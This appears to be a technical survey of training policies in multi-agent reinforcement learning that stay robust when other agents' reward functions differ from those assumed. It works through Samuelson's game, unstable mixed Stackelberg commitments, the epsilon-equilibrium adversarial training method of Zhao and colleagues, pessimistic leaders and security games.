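# Training policies that hold up when other agents' reward functions are not the ones assumed

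## Why a small error about others' goals can cause a large loss

Multi-agent reinforcement learning produces decision rules, called policies, by trial and error in a simulation with several decision-makers. A designer who wants a tax schedule, a bidding strategy or a driving policy simulates the taxpayers, bidders or drivers it will affect. Each simulated agent gets a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and tries to make that number large. The designer's policy and the simulated agents then learn together. The resulting policy does well against those agents, but the people or programs it meets afterwards may have slightly different goals. A slightly wrong assumption often does little damage, but in some games a tiny error in one assumed reward function makes the designer lose half the payoff, even though the learning algorithm worked perfectly.

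The usual model for such a simulation is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed it as a replacement for the Markov decision process, a single-agent model that treats any other agents as part of the environment and assumes their behaviour never changes. Littman studied only the case of two agents with exactly opposed goals. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) trained a tax policy in a larger game, a simulated economy where four taxpayers work, trade and earn income on a 25-by-25 grid and a policymaker taxes them.

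The *principal* is the agent whose policy the designer trains, which in that economy is the policymaker. Another agent's *nominal reward* is the reward function assumed for it in the simulation. A taxpayer's nominal reward might be the value of income after tax, minus the labour of earning it.

### Samuelson's game

A small error about another player's goals can cause a large loss even in a game with one state and one move per player. Zhao and colleagues use a two-by-two game that they credit to Samuelson. The row player is the principal and chooses T or B, while the column player chooses L or R. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

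| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| B | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

A *best response* is a strategy that maximises an agent's own reward given what the others do. In this table, the column player's best response to T is L, which pays 100, while R pays 99. An agent's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by switching alone to its best fixed alternative. If the players choose T and R, the column player's regret is 1 and the row player's is 49. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent, choosing independently, plays a best response to the others, so no agent has any regret. This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, at T and L.

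A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution of play from which no agent gains by switching alone to one fixed action. The agents' choices need not be independent and may be coordinated by a shared signal. For example, two drivers who obey a traffic light are in such an equilibrium, because neither would do better by deciding in advance to always drive through. If no agent's regret exceeds a *slack* ε, the joint play is an *ε-equilibrium*. With the row player fixed at T, R counts as near-optimal for the column player once ε reaches 1.

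In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and the followers respond to it. For example, a tax authority is a leader if it publishes its rates before people decide how much to work. The commitment may be *pure*, meaning a single action, or *mixed*, meaning a probability for each action. The standard solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the follower picks a best response, breaking any tie in the leader's favour, and the leader commits to the strategy with the highest payoff, anticipating that response. In Samuelson's game, the row player should commit to T, because the column player then responds with L and both get 100.

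The table may be slightly wrong about the column player's rewards. The *reward error* γ is the largest difference, over all outcomes, between an agent's true reward and its nominal one. If the column player's true payoff is half a point lower for L and half a point higher for R, both actions are worth 99.5 against T, so the column player is indifferent between them. If the error is 0.51 instead, L is worth 99.49 and R is worth 99.51. The column player then switches to R, and the row player's payoff from T falls from 100 to 50.

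An error of about half of one percent in the column player's payoffs has halved the principal's payoff, even though the principal's own reward and policy are unchanged. Errors below 0.5 have no effect, so they give no warning of this loss. An error above 0.5 need not change the column player's choice, because it may make L more attractive instead. A column player who has the assumed rewards but does not care about one point in a hundred would cause the same loss, which is why several of the methods for wrong rewards also cover careless opponents.

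Action B would have given the row player 99 whatever the column player did. A policy optimised on the nominal payoffs will not learn to play B, because B earns one point less than T against L. More training increases the potential loss. If the row player puts probability p on T, it earns 99 + p when the column player plays L and 99 − 49p when the column player plays R. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 1 therefore adds half a point to the score in simulation, which appears on the training curve as improvement, but takes 24.5 points off the payoff against a column player who prefers R.

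### What the principal does not know

The general problem has the same shape. Number the principal 0 and the other agents 1 to N. Agent i has a nominal reward uᵢ and a true reward ũᵢ, and the two differ by at most γ:

|ũᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a)| ≤ γ for every outcome a.

The principal picks a policy x₀, possibly a randomised one. The other agents respond to it with some joint behaviour x that is an equilibrium among themselves under their true rewards ũ. The principal then receives expected reward u₀(x₀, x). It wants to choose x₀ to maximise this reward, but x depends on ũ, and the training environment supplies only an estimate of ũ, written u. Zhao and colleagues state the problem in this form and describe the simulation's reward functions as "potentially inaccurate" estimates.

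With a single follower, "an equilibrium among themselves" just means a best response. With several, there may be many equilibria, so the principal may not know which one they will play even if it has every reward function exactly right. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) explains why the principal should not assume they will play the one it prefers. A single follower earns the same from each of its best responses, so it might as well choose the one that is best for the principal. But with several followers, the principal's preferred equilibrium may leave some of them worse off than another equilibrium would and none better off, so they have no reason to choose it. The set of equilibria is also very sensitive to the principal's policy. In practice, the principal usually has only an approximately optimal policy, and the followers' equilibria under that policy may be quite different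 from those under the exact optimum.

Many of the methods handle both doubts by defining an *uncertainty set* of reward functions or behaviours, then looking for a policy that does well against the worst member of that set.

An error about other agents' goals is different from the errors people usually worry about in simulators. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts those into gaps in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. For a delivery robot, the real camera may blur where the simulated one did not, the motors may respond differently to a command, the floor may be more slippery, or the reward used in training may miss part of what the owner wants. These gaps all concern the robot and its physical surroundings, and the reward is the robot's own, so a simulation could have none of them and still be wrong about what the pedestrians want.

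For any fixed policy of the principal, an error about other agents' rewards amounts to a transition error, because those agents are part of the environment. But the standard remedies for transition errors can fail here. They randomly perturb the parameters of the simulator's dynamics during training, or optimise against shifts of unknown but bounded size, and a designer who thinks the model is nearly right will choose small perturbations and tight bounds. In Samuelson's game, a reward error of 0.51 moves the probability of R from 0 to 1, which is the largest transition shift possible. In general, the shift also depends on the principal's policy, because the followers respond to it, and randomly perturbing friction coefficients does not capture that dependence.

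Followers may also misjudge the leader, which is a separate error. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers whose rewards the leader knows exactly, but who see only a finite number of the leader's moves and have to estimate the leader's mixed strategy from them.

### Why the payoff jumps

When a follower has finitely many actions, its best response is the action with the highest expected reward. If the rewards change gradually, the best response stays the same until the second-best action overtakes it, then switches abruptly. The *margin*, m, is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. A reward error of γ can lower the best action's expected reward by γ and raise the second-best's by γ, so the response stays the same if 2γ < m, but some error of that size changes it if 2γ > m. In Samuelson's game the margin is 1, so the threshold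 is 0.5.

The follower loses nothing at the point where it swaps one action for the other, because both are worth the same to it. They may be worth very different amounts to the leader, whose payoffs need not be related to the follower's. The leader's payoff is therefore discontinuous in the follower's rewards. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) notes that in games with discrete actions, an agent's equilibrium payoff is typically not continuous in the other agents' parameters, and a slight change in a follower's payoffs may cause a significant drop in the leader's.

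Zero-sum games are the exception, because the leader's payoff is the follower's with the sign reversed. When the follower is indifferent between two actions, the leader is too, so the leader loses nothing if the follower switches between them. The leader's best commitment in a zero-sum game is also the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff against any response, so even a follower with completely different goals cannot push the leader below that guarantee. Small errors cause large losses in games where the players' interests partly coincide. T is worth 100 to the row player only because the column player, for its own reasons, chooses the action that suits the row player, and it prefers that action by only one point.

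If margins were usually comfortable, the discontinuity would be a curiosity. For an important class of policies they are zero.

### Optimal mixed commitments sit on a tie

Consider a follower who likes to match the leader. It earns 1 for answering U with X or D with Y, and 0 otherwise. Give the leader these payoffs (the leader's come first in each cell):

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
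| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays U, which is better for it in either column. The follower's best response is X, so the leader gets 2. The leader can earn more by committing in advance to play U with probability p. If p is below 1/2, the follower prefers Y and the leader earns 3 + p. This rises with p, so the leader chooses p = 1/2, where the follower is indifferent between X and Y. The leader then earns 3.5 if the follower chooses Y, but only 1.5 if it chooses X, which is less than the 2 it would get without commitment.

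Bulinski, White and Nguyen proved in *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026) that optimal mixed commitments are almost always unstable. An optimal commitment is *unstable* if the follower has another best response to it that gives the leader a strictly lower payoff. When both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A second version of the theorem fixes the follower's payoffs and draws only the leader's at random. Mixed optimal commitments are still unstable, but for some follower payoffs a pure one can be unstable too.

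The proof starts by dividing the leader's mixed strategies into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the leader's payoff is linear inside it, so the payoff reaches its maximum at a corner. If the optimum is unique and mixed, it must lie where two regions meet. Otherwise the leader could move a little in both directions without changing the follower's response, and the optimum would not be at a corner. The follower is therefore indifferent between two responses at the optimum. The commitment is stable only if the leader is also indifferent between them, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random.

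Bulinski and colleagues define the *gap* as the difference between the leader's payoff when the follower breaks the tie in its favor and its payoff under the follower's most harmful best response. In the matching game, the gap is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. They draw the leader's payoffs uniformly from [−W, W] and bound the probability that the optimal commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ. The bound is a constant times Δ/W, where the constant depends only on the numbers of actions. For the matching follower, their argument gives a bound of 2Δ/W. So with payoffs between −100 and 100, the chance of a mixed optimal commitment with a gap of 1 or less is at most 2 percent.

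As they point out, this does not make large gaps likely, since the optimal commitment may well be pure. It does make the harmless case unlikely, where the commitment is mixed but little depends on how the tie is broken. The constant also grows with the number of corners, which can be enormous in games with many actions, and in such games the bound is informative only about very small gaps.

This appears to contradict an older result. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set of payoff tables. In those games, the optimistic value, which assumes the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, equals the pessimistic value, which assumes the follower breaks them against the leader. The published version,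 *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), also showed that this payoff is at least as high as any the leader gets from a Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. People have used the equality of the two values to justify assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

The two results concern different things, the value the leader can approach and the specific commitment it makes. The pessimistic value is a limit that the leader can approach but never reach. In the matching game, if the leader moves from p = 1/2 to p = 0.49, Y becomes strictly better for the follower, so there is no tie to break and the leader earns 3.49. At p = 0.499 it earns 3.499. The leader can therefore get as close to 3.5 as it likes even against a hostile follower, but not by committing to p = 1/2, which is what a program that solves for the strong Stackelberg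 equilibrium returns.

When the assumed rewards may be wrong, the leader has to retreat further from p = 0.5. The follower prefers Y by a margin of 1 − 2p. At p = 0.499 the margin is 0.002, so a reward error just above 0.001 can change the follower's response and leave the leader with 1.499. At p = 0.45 the margin is 0.1, so every error below 0.05 is harmless and the leader gets 3.45. The coincidence of values means that the leader can get close to the optimum, but the closer it gets, the smaller the error that can change the follower's response. How far to retreat depends on how wrong the rewards might be, and the robust Stackelberg equilibrium of Gan and colleagues formalises that judgement.

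Sampling error, which Muthukumar and Sahai study, causes a loss at the same point. They prove that when a game is not zero-sum and the optimal commitment is mixed, the commitment's payoff is not robust to even infinitesimal uncertainty in what the follower observes. In the matching game, suppose the leader plays p = 1/2 and the follower counts an odd number of past moves. However many moves the follower has seen, the majority is U half of the time, and the follower then answers X. Over both cases, the leader averages 2.5 instead of the 3.5 it expected. Muthukumar and Sahai's remedy is again to move the commitment slightly into the interior of the region where the follower responds as the leader wishes.

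A leader could avoid this problem by making only pure commitments, but it would give up the benefit of commitment. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in non-degenerate two-player games, a pure optimal commitment and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader had a better reply to the follower's action, it could gain by shifting a little probability towards that reply without changing the follower's response. So a leader who does better by committing than in every Nash equilibrium must be using a mixed commitment, and by the theorem of Bulinski and colleagues, that commitment almost always leaves the follower with tied best responses.

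This matters most in practice in security. The deployed systems that Bulinski and colleagues list include patrol planning at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard, where schedules are meant to be unpredictable to attackers. Wherever the best schedule leaves the attacker indifferent between two targets that matter unequally to the defender, the defender is relying on the attacker to break the tie in the defender's favor. This is true even though the theorem about almost all games may not hold for these models. The defender's payoffs in them depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard is there, and payoff tables with that much structure are a negligible fraction of all tables.

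A pure and stable commitment can still be unsafe. In Samuelson's game, T is a pure commitment and L is the only best response to it, yet an error of 0.51 causes a loss of 50 points. Stability in this sense rules out exact ties but not narrow margins, which are common when agents have many options. If a follower's payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, the better of two actions leads by 1 point or less about 2 percent of the time. With ten actions, the best leads the runner-up by that little about 10 percent of the time, and with a hundred, 63 percent. An agent in a Markov game chooses among whole policies, and there are vastly more than a hundred of them. Many of the near-best policies will differ in ways that do not affect the principal's payoff, so the calculation overstates the danger by some unknown amount. A designer still has to check each policy for a wide margin.

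There are four approaches to protecting a trained policy from this large loss. The first trains the principal against the most harmful response that is still nearly an equilibrium for the other agents. The second places bounds directly on the other player's payoffs. The third uses robust or smoothed equilibria, which make every player hedge, including the principal. The fourth samples other agents' goals from a distribution or learns them from behaviour, instead of guarding against the worst case.

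## Training against the worst near-equilibrium response

Zhao and colleagues protect the principal by changing the opponents it trains against. Their simulated agents look for the behaviour that hurts the principal most, but they may not stray far from what their assumed rewards would lead them to do. They posted a first version in June 2021 as ERMAS, short for Epsilon-Robust Multi-Agent Simulation, and a revised version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023. The revised version states the principal's problem as

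max over x₀ of [ min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x) ].

The *behaviour set* X(x₀) is the set of joint strategies x that the other agents might play in response to the policy x₀. The inner minimum is the principal's lowest payoff across these responses, which is the policy's worst-case value. The outer maximum is the highest worst-case value across policies, and training seeks the policy that achieves it. This reduces to ordinary training if the set contains only the response that an ordinary simulation produces. If the set contains every conceivable response, the principal also prepares for opponents that would do themselves severe harm to hurt it.

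A designer could build the set from data or knowledge of the field. Zhao and colleagues instead use game theory, assuming that the agents are roughly rational. When there are several followers, each one's best action depends on what the others do, and few games have actions that are best whatever the others do. The researchers therefore use equilibria, and choose coarse correlated equilibria over Nash equilibria because followers may coordinate through shared information. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee over the larger set covers both. Finding the worst member exactly is NP-hard in general for either set.

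### From a reward error to a slack

So far the set depends on the simulation having the other agents' rewards right. The direct way to remove this dependence would be to go through every reward function within γ of the nominal one, find the equilibria under each, and take the worst. That would add a third, large layer of search to an objective that already has two. In one of Zhao and colleagues' test games, which has four players with seven actions each, a reward function is a table of 2,401 numbers, and each of the principal's three opponents has its own.

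Zhao and colleagues replace all these tables with one number, the slack ε. The behaviour set becomes the set of ε-equilibria, in which no agent's regret *under the nominal rewards* exceeds ε. The simulator already contains the nominal rewards, so the designer does not have to construct or solve an alternative game.

The replacement works because a small change in rewards can create only a small regret. Suppose the agents play x, which is an equilibrium under their true rewards ũ. Take any agent i and any fixed action b it might switch to, and write (b, x₋ᵢ) for the play in which agent i switches to b and the rest carry on as in x. The nominal reward is within γ of the true one at every outcome, so it is also within γ on average:

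uᵢ(x) ≥ ũᵢ(x) − γ.

Since x is an equilibrium under the true rewards, switching does not pay:

ũᵢ(x) ≥ ũᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ).

The two reward functions are also within γ of each other after the switch:

ũᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − γ.

Putting the three lines together gives

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) − 2γ.

The agent's regret under the nominal rewards is therefore at most 2γ. The error counts twice because the nominal rewards may undervalue what the agent does and overvalue the alternative. Real agents may also optimise imperfectly. If each agent stops improving once its true regret is δ or less, the second line loses δ, and the slack has to be

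ε = 2γ + δ.

In Samuelson's game, an error of 0.51 can make the column player choose R, which has a nominal regret of 1. The formula gives a slack of 1.02, so the behaviour set correctly includes R.

Proposition 1 of the paper instead sets the slack to the largest of three terms: γ for a reward error, 2δ for imperfect optimisation, and a term for agents who care about later rounds. The factor 2 should be on γ, not δ. The paper's proof matches ε-equilibria with reward errors of ε/2, which agrees with the derivation above. A designer who used the printed formula for an error of 0.51 would set the slack to 0.51 and leave out a column player who always plays R.

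Taking the largest term is also a mistake when several failings occur together, which the proposition is meant to cover. Suppose a reward error of 0.4 makes L worth 99.6 and R worth 99.4 to the column player, who also ignores differences of up to 0.25. The player may then choose R, which still has a nominal regret of 1. The printed formula gives a slack of only 0.5, which is too small to include R, while the sum 2γ + δ gives 1.05, which is enough.

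The slack term for later rounds is too large to be useful. If an agent weighs a reward t rounds ahead by βᵗ, the term is M/(1 − β), where M is the agent's largest absolute reward. This is at least M, and no agent's regret can exceed M when rewards are never negative, so the slack then admits every behaviour. A term of 2βM/(1 − β) would be enough, because the future rewards add up to at most βM/(1 − β). This term is small for a short-sighted agent.

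In a Markov game, an outcome is a whole episode, so reward errors can add up across steps. The tax simulation runs for 1,000 steps, so if a taxpayer's reward is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can be wrong by 10 over the episode, and the slack has to be 20. But some errors do not affect behaviour. If a taxpayer's true reward is 5 points higher than the nominal one at every outcome, γ is 5, yet the taxpayer ranks its options the same way. Unless the designer subtracts such constant offsets before measuring γ, the slack will be much too large.

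### The behaviour set is larger than the reward set

The derivation shows that every equilibrium under slightly different rewards is a near-equilibrium under the nominal ones. In their proof, Zhao and colleagues also claim the converse, which would make the two sets identical. The converse is false when agents randomise, but it holds when each agent plays one definite action, because raising every agent's reward by ε/2 at the joint action they play and lowering it by ε/2 everywhere else removes any regret of up to ε.

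An agent that tosses a fair coin between an action worth 0 and an action worth 2 earns 1 on average and could have earned 2, so its regret is 1. Tossing the coin is optimal only if both actions are worth the same, which takes a reward error of 1. If the converse held, an error of 0.5 would be enough, but that can bring the values no closer than 0.5 and 1.5. The mismatch grows with a more lopsided coin. An agent that picks the worse action one time in a hundred has a regret of only 0.02, but making that behaviour optimal still takes an error of 1.

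This makes a difference in Samuelson's game. R is always worth one point less than L to the column player, so playing R with probability q has a regret of q. If the row player plays T with probability p, it earns 99 + p(1 − 50q). With a slack of ε, the worst case is q = min(ε, 1), so the row player should choose T if ε is below 0.02 and B if it is above. A slack of 0.02 corresponds to a reward error of 0.01. When the reward error is between 0.01 and the threshold of 0.5, the method therefore chooses B even though T is perfectly safe against errors of that size.

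That excess caution costs one point out of a hundred. It costs more in the matching game of the previous section, where the leader's best commitment is on a tie. If the leader plays U with probability p below 1/2, the follower prefers Y by 1 − 2p, so it can play X with probability ε/(1 − 2p) before its regret reaches ε. Each switch from Y to X costs the leader 2. The leader's worst-case value is therefore

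3 + p − 2ε/(1 − 2p).

For slacks ε up to 0.25, the leader's guaranteed payoff is highest at p = 1/2 − √ε, where it equals 3.5 − 2√ε. A reward error of 0.05 requires a slack of 0.1, so the leader plays p ≈ 0.18 and is guaranteed only 2.87. If it guarded against reward errors alone, it would be guaranteed almost 3.45.

A stricter kind of near-equilibrium, the *well-supported* ε-equilibrium, corresponds exactly to bounded errors in the rewards. It requires every action an agent ever plays to be within ε of its best response, whereas an ordinary ε-equilibrium requires this only of the agent's average payoff. A proof in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) shows that if every payoff in a two-player game may change by up to γ, the Nash equilibria of the resulting games are exactly the well-supported 2γ-equilibria of the original game.

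Applying the derivation above to each action separately proves one half of the result. For the other half, let v be the value of an agent's best action. Every action the agent uses is worth between v − 2γ and v, so changing its value by at most γ can bring it to v − γ. Lowering the value of each unused action by at most γ can bring it to v − γ or less. The actions in use are then tied for best, so the agent cannot gain by changing how it mixes them.

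Balcan and Braverman also give an example where the two definitions allow different play, with the same structure as the column player's choice in Samuelson's game. Each player has one action that is worse by a fixed amount, ε₀, whatever the other player does. If the slack ε is less than ε₀, a well-supported near-equilibrium never uses the bad action, but an ordinary near-equilibrium can use it with probability ε/ε₀. Setting ε₀ = 1 gives the small probability of R that makes the row player switch from T to B.

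The ordinary definition of near-equilibrium is easier to use in training. Regret is an average, so a simulation can estimate it from the rewards that agents collect. Checking that play is well supported requires evaluating every action the agents use, including rare ones. The limits on regret are also linear in the joint distribution of play, which suits standard optimisation methods.

The slack ε also covers occasional mistakes. Suppose the column player has exactly the assumed rewards but plays R by mistake 3% of the time. Learning agents that keep exploring make mistakes like this. T then earns 98.5 on average, less than the 99 from B. A designer who expects such mistakes is right to choose B at a slack of 0.03, but one who worries only about wrong rewards gives up a point without any benefit. The method treats both designers the same way because ε does not separate mistakes from wrong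 rewards.

### How the algorithm finds a harmful response

For a fixed policy of the principal, the inner problem is to minimise u₀(x) while keeping each agent's regret, Regᵢ(x), at or below ε. Zhao and colleagues use a *Lagrangian*, which turns each limit into a price for exceeding it. Agent i gets a price λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and the problem becomes

min over x, max over λ ≥ 0 of u₀(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ [Regᵢ(x) − ε].

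If an agent's regret is above ε, a higher multiplier penalizes the excess more heavily. If its regret is below ε, the multiplier can fall, which leaves the agent freer to do harm.

Minimising this over all joint behaviours at once would take a central planner. Algorithm 1 of the paper divides the work among the agents instead. The first part of an agent's regret, what its best alternative would earn, depends only on the others' play. So if agent i ignores its effect on the other agents' regrets, the part of the expression it controls is u₀ − λᵢuᵢ, and it should try to make λᵢuᵢ − u₀ large. Dividing by 1 + λᵢ keeps the numbers on a steady scale and gives the blended reward

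ûᵢ = (λᵢuᵢ − u₀) / (1 + λᵢ).

The agent cares only about hurting the principal when λᵢ = 0, and gives equal weight to its own reward and the principal's loss when λᵢ = 1. As λᵢ grows, it behaves more like an ordinary selfish agent. This is an approximation because it ignores the other agents' regrets. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on the loss only for a slower version of the algorithm and a class of games called smooth games.

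The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate each agent's regret, r̂ᵢ, under the current play.
2. Update each multiplier to λᵢ + α(r̂ᵢ − ε), or to 0 if that is negative, where α is a small step size.
3. Let the agents learn by self-play on their blended rewards for a number of rounds, and record how they play.

At the end, it returns the principal's average payoff over all the recorded play, which estimates the policy's worst-case value.

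The plus sign in step 2 corrects the paper's printed update, λᵢ − α(r̂ᵢ − ε). The paper also has a minus sign before the sum in the Lagrangian. Those two formulas are consistent if the multipliers are negative, but the blended reward needs positive ones. With the printed sign, an agent with too much regret would get a lower multiplier, put less weight on its own reward and build up more regret.

Samuelson's game shows the difference. When the row player is fixed at T, switching from L to R lowers the column player's payoff by 1 point and the row player's by 50, so the blended reward favours R as long as λ is below 50. If the slack is 0.2 and λ starts at 8, the column player chooses R and has a regret of 1, and the corrected rule raises λ until it passes 50. The column player then switches to L, its regret drops to 0, and λ falls. Each round of R raises λ by 0.8α and each round of L lowers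 it by 0.2α, so in the long run the column player chooses R in one round out of five. Its average regret is 0.2, as intended, and the row player averages 90. Since B gives the row player 99 whatever the column player does, a principal trained on these estimates learns to prefer B.

With the printed sign, λ would fall from 8 to 0 and the column player would always choose R. If λ started at 60, it would rise indefinitely and the column player would always choose L. The slack would make no difference in either case. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, regret rises with the slack, which suggests the sign error is in the text and not in the code.

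The method also trains the principal, interleaving its learning with the agents'. Periodically, copies of the agents train on their nominal rewards while the principal's policy stays fixed, and the improvement in a copy's reward is the estimate of regret. The original agents then train on their blended rewards, and the principal learns from the resulting play at a slower rate.

This estimate differs from regret, which is what an agent would gain by switching *alone*, because in their pseudocode all the copies learn at the same time. Suppose the agents are cooperating at the principal's expense. Each would gain by defecting alone, but if they all defect they may all lose, so the estimate can be negative when every agent's true regret is positive. The estimate will also be too low if a copy has not trained long enough. Both errors let the agents' true regret exceed the slack.

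That may explain why the larger experiments include slacks of −10 and −30. Negative slacks would make little sense for agents who choose independently, because their true regret is never negative. For the tax simulation, the researchers chose the slack by trying several values in a validation environment. So in practice ε is a tuning parameter, and a designer with a good estimate of γ cannot just set ε to 2γ + δ and expect the trained policy to have the corresponding guarantee.

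### Testing the search on its own

Before training any principal, Zhao and colleagues tested the search for harmful behaviour in a game where the principal only watches. Two agents control a position on a 4-by-4 grid for 500 steps. At each step, one agent moves it up or down and the other moves it left or right, and the square they reach determines both their rewards. The game has one Nash equilibrium, a tragedy of the commons in which each agent pursues its own reward and both earn little. The principal's payoff is high at that equilibrium, so an adversarial search should lead the agents away from it.

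The agents reached the Nash equilibrium under ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, and also under the adversarial method when the slack was small. With larger slacks, they moved to outcomes where the principal earned less, and the agents' regret per step increased with the slack. In this game, the slack therefore controls how much the agents sacrifice to hurt the principal, as intended.

The harmful outcomes also gave the agents more reward than the Nash equilibrium did. Similarly, sellers who quietly keep prices high could each gain by undercutting the others, so each has some regret, but together they do better at the buyer's expense. A set of near-equilibria can include mild collusion of this kind, which the principal would not have seen in ordinary simulation.

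It is less clear how close the search came to the true worst case, because Zhao and colleagues did not compute the worst ε-equilibrium for comparison. The game may also be easy to search, since the agents share an interest in leaving the equilibrium. The agents might have found it harder to discover behaviour that hurts both the principal and themselves.

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) have since compared several forms of adversarial training in a larger economic model, a macroeconomic simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they report that the policies became resilient to the kinds of gap between simulation and reality that they had trained on, and to other kinds. That is encouraging for a designer who cannot list in advance every way the real agents may differ.

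### Zero slack and unlimited slack

When the slack is zero, the behaviour set contains only exact equilibria. The principal then trusts the assumed rewards and the agents' rationality, and guards only against the agents settling on an equilibrium that is bad for it. Game theorists call this pessimistic equilibrium selection. When the slack is larger than any regret an agent could have, the set contains every behaviour. The assumed rewards then no longer matter, and the principal plays its *security strategy*, the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff whatever the others do.

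In Samuelson's game, the row player switches from T to its security strategy, B, as soon as the slack passes 0.02. The change is more gradual in the matching game, where the leader's worst-case value starts near 3.5, falls to 2.5 at a slack of 0.25 and reaches 2 at a slack of 0.5. From there on, the leader does best by playing U, which guarantees it 2 against any follower.

Even the zero-slack case can matter a great deal. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an example in which the leader has two actions, and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers earn nothing unless their choices match, and the leader loses whatever they earn in total. After the leader's first action, the followers get 2 each if they match on 0 and 3 each if they match on 1. After its second action, they get 1 each for matching on 0 and 100 each for matching on 1. Matching on either number is an equilibrium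 after either action. An optimistic leader picks the second action, expecting the followers to match on 0 so that it loses only 2. But the followers would much rather match on 1, in which case the leader loses 200. A pessimistic leader picks the first action and loses at most 6.

### A theory of the pessimistic leader in continuous time

The same paper, from July 2026, develops a theory of such a leader with several followers in continuous time, where all the players influence the drift of a randomly moving state. It defines the leader's value as the limit, as the slack ε shrinks to zero, of the best worst-case value the leader can secure against ε-equilibria. One reason for taking this limit is that exact equilibria may not exist, while near-equilibria exist under weaker conditions. Another is that an exact equilibrium can predict the followers' behavior poorly.

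A second example makes this point. Two followers each choose any number from 0 upward, a₁ and a₂, and both receive

a₁a₂ / [(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)].

If one follower chooses a positive number, the other has no best response, because it can always gain by choosing a larger number. The only exact equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn nothing. But if both choose very large numbers, they earn almost 1 each and can gain almost nothing by choosing larger ones, so for any ε > 0, large enough numbers form an ε-equilibrium. The leader chooses a₀ and earns 4a₀ − a₀² − 2φa₀, where φ is the followers' common payoff. A leader who plans for the exact equilibrium, with φ = 0, chooses a₀ = 2 and expects 4. If the followers earn almost 1 each, this choice gives the leader almost nothing. A leader who allows for ε-equilibria can secure at most about 1, however small ε is.

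This gap between zero slack and vanishing slack requires the followers to have infinitely many actions. With finitely many, near-equilibria approach exact equilibria as the slack shrinks, and in the matching game the worst-case value 3.5 − 2√ε returns to 3.5. This convergence is not guaranteed in a simulation with continuous prices, bids or speeds, so a designer who is confident of the assumed rewards may still want a small positive slack.

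The paper describes earlier work by Guo, Hu and Zhang, who kept the slack fixed in a discrete-time model with a very large population of followers. They found that the leader's value is unstable under small changes to the model and can jump as the slack varies. A designer would therefore do better to examine a range of slacks than to rely on one.

The theory replaces the limits on the followers' behaviour with a penalty, much as Algorithm 1 does. It searches all behaviours, not just near-equilibria, and adds λ times a measure of how far the followers are from equilibrium. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* proves that, as λ goes to infinity, the leader's value in this easier problem rises to the value defined by the limit. In Samuelson's game, a multiplier of 50 is enough for every slack between 0 and 1, because regret grows in proportion to the probability of R. The continuous-time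 penalty is much weaker for small departures from equilibrium, so λ has to keep growing. In one example with an explicit solution, the remaining shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

Solving the penalised problem is harder, because the leader's best plan can change as time passes. Suppose the leader and a single opponent start at the same point on a line, and each can move forward at any speed from 0 to 1 until time T. The leader wants to finish close to the opponent, who knows the leader's plan and wants to finish far away. The leader's best plan is to move at speed 1/2, which takes it to T/2, so the opponent can finish at most T/2 away. Suppose the opponent has stood still until time 2T/3. The leader is then at T/3, and the opponent can no longer get past T/3. If the leader could replan, it would stop where it is, and the opponent could finish at most T/3 away.

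Dynamic programming, which works out a plan backwards from the end, assumes that the best plan at the start remains the best plan later on. Many reinforcement-learning methods rely on the same assumption when they estimate the value of a state. The paper tries to avoid this assumption by modeling how the probability distribution of the state evolves, instead of the state itself, and derives an equation for the leader's value from that model. The derivation is heuristic because it needs technical conditions that the paper's leader-follower problem violates, and the complete solution remains open.

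## Bounding the other player's payoffs directly

Searching through every reward function within γ of the nominal one takes far too much computation in most games, so the previous section replaced the search with a slack on regret. The direct search takes little computation in one well-studied family of games, where the problem is to schedule guards against an attacker. Researchers set a lowest and a highest plausible value for each of the attacker's payoffs, then look for the schedule with the best guaranteed result over every combination of values in those ranges.

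A *security game* is a Stackelberg game between a defender, who is the principal, and an attacker. The defender has n targets and m guards, with m < n, and commits to a probability cᵢ of guarding each target i. These probabilities, called the *coverage*, add up to m. The attacker knows the coverage but not where the guards will be, and attacks one target. Each player's payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it is guarded.

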